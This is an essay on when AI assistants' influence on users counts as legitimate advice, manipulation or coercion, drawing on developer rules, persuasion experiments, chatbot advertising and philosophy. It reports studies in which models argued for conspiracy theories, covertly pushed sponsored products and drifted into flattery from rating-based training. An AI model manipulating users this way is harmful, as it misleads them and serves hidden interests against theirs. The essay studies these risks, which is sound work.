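If an assistant is more like an adviser than a notebook, people need to know when its advice deserves their trust. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), addresses this question for "epistemic AI agents". These systems pursue goals such as finding or checking information without sustained human input, and they actively shape what other people know. Today's assistants already do some of this, and Marchal and colleagues expect later ones to act as scientists, journalists and teachers.

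They first ask that an agent be competent. It should answer factual questions correctly and distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, which current models often confuse. Where experts disagree, it should be able to explain why.

They also ask for falsifiability, meaning that an agent should state its claims so that someone could prove them wrong. On request, it should give its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources and say when its conclusion would no longer hold. For Mara, the last of these might be "Switch, unless you'll need the money within three years." Finally, they ask for intellectual honesty, which includes telling the truth, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and changing one's mind when the evidence changes.

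The demand for falsifiability makes "reasons the user can examine" something engineers could try to build. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties with it. The first is that the reasoning a model displays is often a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached. This matters little if the argument stands on its own, since a fund's fees are the same whatever led the model to recommend it, but it matters more when Mara has to take part of the argument on trust. If a broker recommended a fund to earn a commission, she would want to know that even if the arguments for the fund were good.

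People also may not read the reasons. Research that Marchal and colleagues cite suggests that some users ignore complex explanations, while others trust a system more just because it gives one. An assistant can therefore meet every formal requirement of rational persuasion and still persuade people who haven't examined its reasons.

Marchal and colleagues also want agents to "scaffold rather than substitute" a person's reasoning. An agent given a user's notes might ask what the user thinks of the structure, if the user wants that kind of help, instead of offering to turn the notes into a finished essay. They admit that some people would find such an agent unhelpful or pedantic.

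### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both include rules about influence in the documents that describe how their assistants should behave. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues permit Claude to change people's beliefs by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation. In effect, Claude has to predict whether the person would endorse its influence on reflection.

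Businesses that build products on Claude can't switch these protections off. Whatever their instructions, Claude shouldn't use false urgency or threats to manipulate users against their interests, which would rule out both the midnight deadline and the locked account.

Under its constitution, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking, partly because it talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This weakens the comparison with teachers and friends. If Mara's friend has a mistaken theory about small companies, he misleads a few people, who will probably meet someone who disagrees, whereas an assistant with the same theory could mislead millions.

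The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can just write it. If they have said that they want to improve their skills, Claude should help them do that.

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. It bans steering users with an agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. It also prohibits encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

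These rules restrict the assistant's own agenda more clearly than they restrict other people's. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it explained that developers and users can override most of the guidelines within limits OpenAI sets. A fund company that uses the model to talk to customers will want it to recommend the company's funds, and a ban on the assistant having an agenda of its own doesn't settle how hard it may push those funds. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "formal framework for model behavior". Like the constitution, the Model Spec is evidence of what a developer intends, and only experiments can show how far the assistant complies.

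### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that an assistant can change minds with reasons comes from experiments on conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to argument. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported the original experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Their 2,190 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, responding to the evidence each person had given. The control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

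Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average. In the first experiment, it fell about 17 points more on a 100-point scale than in the control group, and roughly a quarter of those who had the debate ended up below the midpoint. The effect was just as large two months later. Participants also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

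Later experiments tested what had made the model persuasive. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions and found that its persuasive effect largely vanished when it had to argue without facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert and others that they were talking to an AI. Neither this nor a more human tone made a significant difference. People seem to have responded to what the model told them rather than to its tone or the supposed objectivity of a machine.

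So far, this supports the argument from reasons. In 2026, however, Costello and colleagues published *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model was as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version had similar results. Participants rated the model more highly when it argued for the conspiracy.

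People evidently respond to what looks like evidence, whether or not it is true. This is unsurprising, since nobody can check a dozen claims about the melting point of steel during a short chat. Participants in the original experiments probably took most of the model's facts on trust too, and their trust was justified only because the facts were accurate.

The 2026 experiments also produced two results that favour the argument from reasons. A corrective conversation reversed the new conspiracy beliefs, and instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to create them. Truth therefore has an advantage when the assistant has to be honest. But the main safeguard is then the assistant's honesty, whereas the argument from reasons relied on the user's scrutiny.

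### Correct verdicts and trusted experts

An objection based on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's work applies even to an assistant that is always right. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) summarises her account of epistemic agency as the view that people judge responsibly only if they are the source of their own judgements. *Althea* takes this to mean that a system replaces someone's epistemic agency, rather than supporting it, when it gives them a correct conclusion. If Mara asks whether a rumour about her fund is true and the assistant answers "no", she gains a true belief without having judged anything.

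Churina and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant, also called Althea, to test whether the benefit of such help lasts. One group received its verdicts with supporting sources, another used it to explore the evidence but got no verdicts, and a third read unrelated news. Immediately afterwards, both Althea groups judged about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for the news readers. Ten days later, on new claims and without the system, all three groups scored between 58% and 62%.

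People who had done their own searches scored 77% on the same new claims. But the researchers added this group later, so they didn't randomise it with the others, and fewer than half its members returned for the second test. The results support the worry about verdicts, but they also count against withholding the verdict as a remedy, since that helped no more than giving it.

The usual reply to Elgin's objection is that people rightly take most of what they know from others. Mara, for example, has never tested whether her blood-pressure pills work. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point in 1985 using a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom couldn't have vouched for the parts outside their specialism. If knowledge required people to do all the reasoning themselves, nobody would know what that paper established, not even its authors. Marchal and colleagues start from the same point,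 reasoning that no one has the time or ability to master every subject.

Someone who relies on an expert can still exercise judgement by deciding whom to trust and about what. In an argument about institutions that tell users how to interpret their own experience, Bye and Kuhlmann draw on two philosophers who set conditions for this. According to Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate only if deferring to it helps people act better on reasons they already have. Mara's reasons include the deposit she needs next spring and her dislike of losses, so an adviser who serves the fund company's reasons instead would fail Raz's condition. Linda Zagzebski holds that it is rational to defer only if the person would still accept the authority's judgement after reflecting on it. Neither condition requires Mara to redo the adviser's analysis.

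The reply changes the original argument, however, because a person who accepts testimony examines the source and not the reasons. People can often examine a human expert this way. Marchal and colleagues point out that peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty all support an expert's credibility, and that assistants will need an equivalent. Mara can find out whether a financial adviser has a licence and earns commission. It is harder for her to find out what an assistant's operator has told it to promote, and models tend to sound overconfident, so their tone is not much of a guide. Even a good record on one subject, such as pensions, may not carry over to another, such as medication, although the assistant will discuss both just as fluently.

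If she can make such checks, she may reasonably follow an honest recommendation to move 40% without hearing the argument for it, though she learns little from it.

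## The case that help always steers

Checking an adviser's licence and commission would protect Mara from a crooked adviser, but sceptics think an honest one would steer her too. They argue that every answer has to frame the question, that tools change the people who use them, that an assistant serves the company that owns it, and that people who can't work without an assistant have to accept its provider's terms. These arguments are independent, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

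### Two accurate answers

Suppose £10,000 in Mara's present fund would have grown to about £13,400 over the past ten years. The other fund lost a third of its value in one of those years and gained 16% in each of the rest, so the same sum would have grown to about £25,400.

The assistant could tell her that the other fund beat hers in nine years out of ten and would have left her almost £12,000 better off. Or it could tell her that if the bad year came again next year, her £10,000 would shrink to about £6,700, and the fund would then have to rise by 50% to recover the loss. Both answers are accurate, but the first might well lead her to move her money and the second to leave it where it is. Even if the assistant gave her both, it would leave out the fees, the tax and every other fund on sale.

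In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that somebody has to arrange the options in a cafeteria or a pension plan, and may as well do so for people's benefit. A sceptic can agree that somebody must and find that alarming, because it means that whoever runs an AI assistant has some influence over every choice people bring to it.

Wording alone can have a large effect. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when they described it as letting 400 people die. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, cite a more recent study in which a language model's framings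 shifted people's attitudes without changing the facts.

No answer is free of influence, as the sceptic says, but influence counts as steering only if it is systematic. If the assistant opened with the growth figure for half its users and the loss for the other half, it would influence all of them without favouring either fund. People can also escape some frames more easily than others. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes research from the universities of Chicago and Toronto in which people analysed documents and built an argument. Those who had enough time did worse if they used AI from the start, partly because they anchored to the model's first framing. Those who thought the problem through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. Mara could protect herself a little by writing down what she thinks before she asks.

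### System 0

That precaution fails if the assistant has already selected what she will think about. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chiriatti and colleagues proposed adding a "System 0", a layer of AI outside the brain that processes large amounts of data before the other two begin. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that this layer was meant to support both intuition and analysis. A sceptic would see it as the framing problem at its worst. Mara could scrutinise the two funds as carefully as she liked and never learn that the assistant had passed over a cheaper third one.

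Xu and colleagues think current products defeat the purpose of System 0, because an assistant gives its user one fluent conclusion, and the user mistakes fluency for accuracy and never engages System 2. They blame designers' belief that the best interface demands the least effort. To show how common this belief is, they used software to classify 1,223 research papers on how people interact with AI. Among the papers from early 2026, 67.3% aimed at effortless use, 19.6% aimed to make AI agents more autonomous, and 13.1% defended human judgement, down from 19.1% the year before. These figures measure what researchers write about, so they can't show how AI affects users' thinking.

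As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose several AI agents that disagree openly, including a devil's advocate, so that the user has to judge between them. This would help Mara if the assistant's case were one-sided, but it would help less with the missing third fund unless one of the agents mentioned it.

Filtering what people see before they think about it is also much older than AI. A newspaper editor decides which of the day's events reach the front page, and readers form their opinions about those. Their protection is that they can buy a second newspaper whose editor has different prejudices. A fair test of an assistant is whether its users have a similar protection, and someone who puts every question to the same model may not.

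### The user the tool has made

The test of reflective endorsement is whether Mara still accepts a choice once she knows what led to it. This test assumes that her standards are her own. Several critics of technology doubted that assumption long before chatbots existed.

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet when she tried it she asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that tools change how people understand the world and themselves. His best example is the clock, which led people to eat at set times instead of when they felt hungry.

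Neil Postman, an American critic of media and education, gave the example of school marks in *Technopoly* (1992). He traced the practice of grading students' papers to a Cambridge tutor in 1792, and thought it had helped to make people believe that the quality of a thought is a quantity. Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest and social critic, argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that people can use some tools for purposes of their own, while other tools let their designers decide what the users will want. (Engelbart expected tools to change thought as well, in his neo-Whorfian hypothesis, but he looked forward to it.)

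Suppose Mara consults the assistant about money for five years, and it always talks about expected return and risk. She learns to think in those terms, and gradually stops asking what the companies in the fund actually make. If someone then explains how the assistant advised her and asks whether she minds, she will say it did a good job, judging it by standards it taught her. Pillay retells a 2012 internet fable about an extreme version of this, in which a magic earring always whispers better advice than its wearer could have thought of. The wearers live unusually happy lives, but by the time they die, the parts of their brains used for higher decisions have withered away.

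This argument is too broad, because it applies to every kind of education. Medical school teaches a student the standards by which she later judges the school. If that made her approval worthless, nobody's approval of anything would count, because everyone gets their standards from somewhere. The sceptic therefore has to say which ways of forming people are bad. Illich did so, and he found some tools acceptable. He approved of the telephone because callers can say whatever they like to whomever they choose. He strongly criticises bad tools, but he doesn't support the claim that help *always* steers.

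Sam Gilbert, a professor at University College London who studies cognition, replies differently. He told Pillay that technology changes people's incentives to use an ability more than it changes the ability itself. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise them. Television and Google once raised similar worries, and Gilbert wants a good argument for why this time is different. His reply works better against the fable of the earring than against Postman, who worried less about lost abilities than about which questions people would come to think worth asking.

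### Whose assistant it is

*Claude is a space to think*, by Anthropic, which sells an AI assistant, contains some of the clearest criticism of commercial motives. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. Any assistant might look into stress, habits and surroundings, but one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept outside the answers reward a company for prolonging conversations, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it competes with OpenAI, which sells ads, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

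OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement, the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and interactions with ads. It labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and promises that they don't influence what ChatGPT tells people. People on the free plan can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

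Qiu and Mei collected the companies' own descriptions of their products as of May 2026. With the later news about ChatGPT added, they look like this:

| Product | What its owner discloses about paid content |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads on the two cheapest plans, Free and Go |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen from the whole conversation, with a sentence explaining the connection |
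| Google's AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some markets within the AI summary of search results |
| Meta AI | No paid placement in chats, but Meta may use the chats to choose ads on its other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings and a buy button; sellers can't pay to appear |
| Claude | No ads or paid placement |

Qiu and Mei found no official account of ads inside Google's Gemini app, and no company that admitted to selling space within its product's generated answers. The boundary between ads and answers is shifting, though. In September, CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reported that some users who click on an ad can now chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI labels these agents and keeps them out of the original chat. If Mara clicked on a fund company's ad, she would be talking to an agent much like the model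 with covert instructions in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, except that she would know who was paying for it.

A company that gives up ads still has commercial motives. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that usage-based fees brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore gains when business customers use Claude more. But Mara would pay a fixed subscription, so a longer chat would earn Anthropic nothing unless she hit her limit and upgraded. Anthropic has also kept the right to revisit its pledge not to run ads, and people in advertising expect it to do so now that it is a public company. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* cites the precedent of Netflix, which resisted ads for years but introduced them in 2022, after losing subscribers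 for the first time in a decade.

Google keeps its users in a different way. Its *Put Gemini to work for you* tells people that Gemini is their best choice if Google already holds their emails, calendar, passwords, photos and payment cards. Each file they add makes Gemini more convenient, but also makes it harder to leave.

All of this establishes motives. To find out whether a motive has reached the answers, Qiu and Mei suggest comparing what the assistant recommends with and without the commercial intervention:

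influence = P(*x* | intervention, *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | no intervention, *u*, *c*)

Here *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences and *c* the conversation. If an assistant recommended the risky fund to 50 customers in 100, and to 65 after the fund company paid, the payment raised the recommendation rate by 15 percentage points. This also answers part of the argument from framing, because the effect of the money can be measured without finding a neutral answer. The calculation is easiest when the assistant names a product. Qiu and Mei think it gets harder when the money changes how the assistant describes a whole class of investments, where it sends Mara next, or what she comes to want over several months.

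Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much such influence is possible. They asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers who used a search engine with the sponsored books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot that showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%, not significantly higher than with the search engine. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, it rose to 61.2%, and it was still 55.5% when they warned readers and labelled the sponsored books. With a chatbot told to hide what it was doing, the figure was lower, at 40.7%, but only 14.6% of readers noticed any bias.

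The usual reply to the sceptic is that human advisers take commission, newspapers sell ads and search engines rank paid results, so an assistant can only fairly be compared with them. In this experiment, an assistant that only put paid products first did little worse than a search engine, but one that argued for them did far worse. Salvi and colleagues didn't include a human salesperson, who might have been as persuasive as the chatbot. They also set the models' instructions themselves, so the results show what a company could do, but not whether any company does it.

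Users can resist this steering to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It finds that a thirty-token request from the user, perhaps twenty words, defeats such recommendations in twelve models. That is encouraging, but the users who most need this protection are those who haven't thought to ask.

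### When nobody can work without it

Illich also argues from dependence. He used the term "radical monopoly" for a kind of product so dominant that people can no longer meet a need without it. Cars had such a monopoly in Los Angeles, where the distances they made possible had practically ruled out walking. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he calculated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car or earning the money to pay for it. He travelled 7,500 miles in that year, or less than five miles for each hour spent. He couldn't give up the car even though it no longer saved him much time.

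The same thing could happen to a profession. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people and AI systems work together, told Pillay that companies assume experts will be there to catch the AI's mistakes, while the AI removes the effortful practice that makes people experts. Suppose a town's solicitors stop teaching juniors to draft contracts because an AI assistant does it well. If the provider triples its price ten years later and demands the right to train its models on their clients' files, the solicitors will agree because nobody in the town can draft a contract without the assistant.

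Whether the provider has coerced the firms depends on what they were entitled to. They had no right to keep the old price forever, so if their contract has run out, the provider is only offering them a bad deal, which they accept because their bargaining position is weak. It would be coercion if the provider threatened to withhold something that was already theirs, such as the contracts stored on its servers or the remaining two years of a service they had paid for. The case is harder if the provider encouraged the firms to stop training juniors because it planned to raise the price later. It would then have helped remove their alternatives, and theories of coercion disagree about how much that matters.

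Weak bargaining power can still be a serious wrong. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The solicitors would be unfree in this sense even before the price went up. The sceptic may do better to object to this lack of freedom than to call every dependence coercion.

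Providers already change their terms without asking users. Google withdrew its old voice assistant from Android phones in the autumn of 2026, which usually left Gemini as the only built-in option. Infobae's *El Asistente de Google desapareció de Android* (2026) reports that Gemini still makes mistakes when it looks up contacts and has trouble with timers and alarms. This is an annoyance rather than coercion because people can still set an alarm by hand, but that would not hold if they had forgotten how.

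The standard reply is that competition limits what a provider can demand. If one company triples its price, the solicitors can move to another or run an open model, which its developer has published for anyone to use on their own machines. This is a good reply when the problem is one greedy company. But publishing a model doesn't move anyone's files and passwords, so rules that let people take their data with them matter just as much. The reply also doesn't address Illich's main point, which was about a kind of product rather than a brand. A driver in Los Angeles can choose between Ford and Toyota and still can't walk to work. Similarly, competition makes it easier to leave one assistant, but people can stop using assistants altogether only if they have kept some skill of their own.

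### From influence to manipulation

Even if all help influences the person who gets it, the sceptic needs a further premise to show that all help manipulates. An explanation of risk influences Mara by giving her more to reason with, not by bypassing or corrupting her reasoning.

The sceptic could argue that any influence a person hasn't noticed and examined bypasses their reasoning. That would be enough to make the case, but it would also mean that Mara's friend manipulated her when he happened to mention the fees before the worst year, and that whoever taught her arithmetic did too. The word "manipulation" would then no longer distinguish the explanation of risk from the fake midnight deadline, and the sceptic couldn't say what was especially wrong with the deadline.

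A better candidate is the view that influence is manipulative if the people behind it chose it because it works on the user, without caring whether it helps her see the reasons. The answer about growth would then be manipulative if a developer had tuned the assistant to give it because it sells more funds, or because users rate cheerful answers highly. The same answer would not be manipulative if the assistant chose it because Mara won't need her savings for twenty years and growth matters most to her.

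That premise makes the sceptic's worry reasonable for real products, since companies do train assistants on people's approval and some sell ads. But the premise needs evidence about each assistant, and it can't support a claim about all of them. If a developer selected answers for accuracy and relevance, took no money from fund companies and checked that its assistant didn't favour one fund without good reason, the assistant's answers would still have frames, but on this account they wouldn't be manipulative.

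## What makes an influence manipulative or coercive

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether an advertiser is manipulative if they say only true things, but say them only because they sell. Much of the disagreement between the three camps comes from differences like this. People who would let an assistant argue with its user usually assume that giving reasons is the opposite of manipulation. Sceptics tend to count any influence the user hasn't noticed as manipulation. Engelbart's followers care most about who makes the decision, so they may object more readily to pressure than to a slanted summary.

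Philosophers have defended at least five accounts of manipulation. Each explains some cases well and has trouble with others.

### Bypassing reason

On the most common account, manipulation is influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning, as Mara's midnight deadline did. Subliminal advertising would be the purest example if it worked the way people imagine. A message would flash past too quickly to notice, and the viewer would buy a Coke without having thought about it. Most everyday manipulation, however, engages the victim's conscious thinking.

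*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives a well-known counterexample to the claim that manipulation always bypasses reason. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he seriously doubts that God exists. Some people vote for him as a result, and it seems fair to say that he has manipulated them. But he hasn't bypassed their reason, because his plan works only if they infer from the quotations that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

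Gorin also gives cases in which the reasons are good, since one could object that Jones corrupted their reasoning by giving it a false premise. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another, a candidate cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She argues persuasively for whatever else the polls favour, and those policies happen to be the right ones. In both cases people respond to good reasons, but Gorin thinks they are still manipulated.

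If he is right, the case for letting an assistant influence people through reasons is incomplete. An assistant could answer Mara's questions about pensions honestly for two months, and she could check every answer and find nothing wrong, yet its purpose could be to make her believe what it said about the risky fund. But the example of the unspoken lie is less decisive than it looks, because you would have had a false belief all along about why the man was being so helpful. A defender of the argument from reasons can therefore keep it by adding that the assistant mustn't mislead people about its purpose.

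The account can also be too broad. If every influence other than an argument bypasses reason, then a job applicant manipulates the interviewer by wearing a suit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this kind of example, along with graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which may give smokers no new information but don't seem manipulative. We could allow appeals to emotion when they are appropriate, but the definition was supposed to help us determine which ones are.

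### Tricks and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. For example, beliefs should be true and relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to move their levers away from those settings. Iago does this to Othello by hinting that Desdemona is unfaithful and planting her handkerchief in Cassio's room. As Iago intended, Othello believes the lie and flies into a jealous rage that the facts don't justify.

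This account explains why the same method can be manipulative in one case and harmless in another. Describing starving children vividly is not manipulative if the aim is to help someone give the children's suffering the weight it deserves. Likewise, an assistant could help Mara imagine losing a third of her savings if she was taking the risk too lightly.

Noggle judges the ideal settings by the influencer's own view of them, by analogy with lying, since a person who says something false but believes it isn't lying. He accepts that on this view a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, although what he does may be worse. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, presses the point with the example of Egon, an extreme narcissist who is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon could play on people's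 feelings without manipulating them. By the same reasoning, the managers of a fund company wouldn't be manipulating customers if they sincerely believed that everyone should own more of their funds.

Some manipulation also involves no trick. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. She may fully understand her situation. Nagging and peer pressure work similarly.

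These cases fit the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she should take it but agrees in order to stay on good terms with him. An assistant could do the same by telling Mara how disappointed it would be if she kept her old fund.

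Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him, so not all manipulation is pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore say only that some manipulation takes this form. Even this claim needs qualifying, because pressure isn't always manipulative. If the risky fund really did close at midnight, the deadline would put Mara under just as much pressure as the invented one, and an assistant that told her about it would be doing its job.

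The simplest definition of manipulation is trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggested that both cause people to make mistakes. A trick produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. This may not cover every case, because a father who buys his daughter a phone after a month of nagging may have correctly judged that ending the nagging was worth the money.

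### Hidden and careless influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. Their account applies well to online services. For example, an app might learn that a user takes more risks when she is tired, and start mentioning a risky fund at eleven at night. She would have no practical way to find out that the app was doing this.

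The second half of the definition makes it narrower than the sceptic's. If the assistant leaves out the fund's fees, Mara can learn about them by asking, whereas she can't easily learn that the operator told it to favour the fund.

A good deal of manipulation is obvious, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that people can know someone is trying to make them feel guilty, yet still feel guilty and act on it. People also know why they see advertisements for camping gear after watching a documentary about the outdoors. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but a nagging teenager's intention is obvious. According to Werner, Susser and his co-authors would count open influence as persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or else as coercion, but neither term fits a guilt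 trip very well.

Klenk thinks all these accounts misidentify what makes influence manipulative. He argues for the view that would help the sceptic most, that manipulation is influencing someone without caring whether the method shows them their reasons. His best example is a politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment, but only because they win votes. The politician doesn't deceive voters about the environment or pressure them, but would have used bad arguments just as happily if they had worked better. Klenk compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

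He gives two conditions that an influencer must meet to avoid manipulating someone. The chosen method must reveal reasons to the other person, and the influencer would have chosen a different method if it hadn't. Taken literally, these conditions would count a conscientious teacher whose explanation confuses the class as manipulating them, so they probably need to refer to what the influencer reasonably believed. The conditions don't require goodwill. A salesman who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine needn't care about the people who read it, as long as he chose the poster because it shows them those benefits.

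The second condition is useful because it leads us to ask whether a developer would drop a style of reply that kept users happy but stopped helping them see their reasons. We might find the answer in the company's records of which versions it tested and what it measured.

The applicant in the suit is a problem for this account too, since people don't choose suits in order to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that parents and lovers often manipulate, and says this needn't be wrong. That is consistent, but it means that to condemn an assistant, we have to show both that it manipulates and that its users were entitled to something better, as people usually are when they ask for advice.

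### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion has its own problem of definition. The modern discussion starts from a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in its entry on coercion. Applied to the company that locks Mara's account, and slightly simplified, his conditions are that:

1. the company aims to stop Mara leaving her money where it is;
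2. it communicates a claim to her;
3. the claim is that if she leaves the money there, the company will do something that makes this less attractive than switching;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she switches;
6. she does so partly to avoid what the company said it would do.

On Nozick's account, if Mara refuses, this is only attempted coercion. Some philosophers deny that coercion has to succeed, because they think it is a technique that can fail. The disagreement matters for testing, because if an assistant threatened a thousand users and none of them complied, it would have coerced nobody on Nozick's account, but its developer should still want to know about the threats.

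These conditions don't distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" also attaches a consequence to a choice. As with the locked account, telling a threat from an offer requires comparing the outcome the person likes less with what would have happened without the proposal, which philosophers call the baseline. A customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, but she wasn't going to get a free one anyway, so refusing leaves her no worse off.

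The result can depend on which baseline we use. Suppose a company has taken a £15 fee from Mara's savings every month for three years. Her contract doesn't allow the fee, but she has never managed to stop it. Now the company's assistant says it will waive the next fee if she moves 40% of her savings into the risky fund. She would rather move the money and avoid the fee than refuse and pay it.

| Baseline | Without the proposal | If Mara refuses | Verdict |
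|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical: what normally happens | She pays £15 | She pays £15 and is no worse off | Offer |
| Moral: what ought to happen | She pays nothing | She pays £15 and is worse off | Threat |

In Nozick's own example, an owner beats his slave every morning, then one day proposes to spare him the next day's beating if he does a certain task. Kiener explains that Nozick judged the proposal against whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat, and by the same reasoning so is Mara's fee.

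Critics have objected to giving the recipient's preference this role. Suppose the company had instead been paying Mara £15 a month by mistake. She would prefer the payments to continue, so under Nozick's rule, a proposal to stop them unless she switched would be a threat, even though she was never entitled to the money.

Alan Wertheimer avoided this by using a moral baseline throughout. He also required that the victim be morally entitled to give in. In Kiener's examples, a threat to trample someone's flowers doesn't entitle them to kill a person, but a threat to cut off their arm may entitle them to damage a car. The requirement seems sensible for Mara too. She could hardly disown a decision about thousands of pounds because of a £15 fee she might reclaim later, but she could if the company were holding her rent money.

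The disadvantage of a moral baseline is that people must settle what everyone is entitled to before they can say who coerced whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raises the question of whether refusing an easy rescue violates a drowning person's rights. If it doesn't, a rescuer who demands the person's house in return is only making an offer. Critics also suspect that moralised accounts are circular, since if we call a proposal coercive because it is wrong, we can't then use its coerciveness to explain why it is wrong. They would rather say that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I'll shoot" is coercing someone, and is right to do so.

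Other philosophers think that offers can coerce too. According to Kiener, David Zimmerman held that an offer coerces someone if the person making it actively prevents them from being better off, for example by offering them a badly paid job while stopping them from finding work elsewhere. Joel Feinberg thought it was enough that the alternative was unacceptable, whoever was responsible. On Feinberg's account, the solicitors who can't draft a contract without their AI provider would therefore be coerced if their only alternative was closing the firm. On Zimmerman's, they would be coerced only if the provider had prevented them from keeping another option. Selling them a convenient product probably doesn't amount to that, but making it impossible for them to move their files might.

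### Manipulation that nobody intends

Each example so far has included a person who wanted something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that fits this pattern less easily, in which an algorithm tests different messages and layouts and keeps the ones that make people buy more or stay longer. It could start using fake deadlines that no employee thought of. Training an assistant to give replies that people rate highly could produce flattery in the same way.

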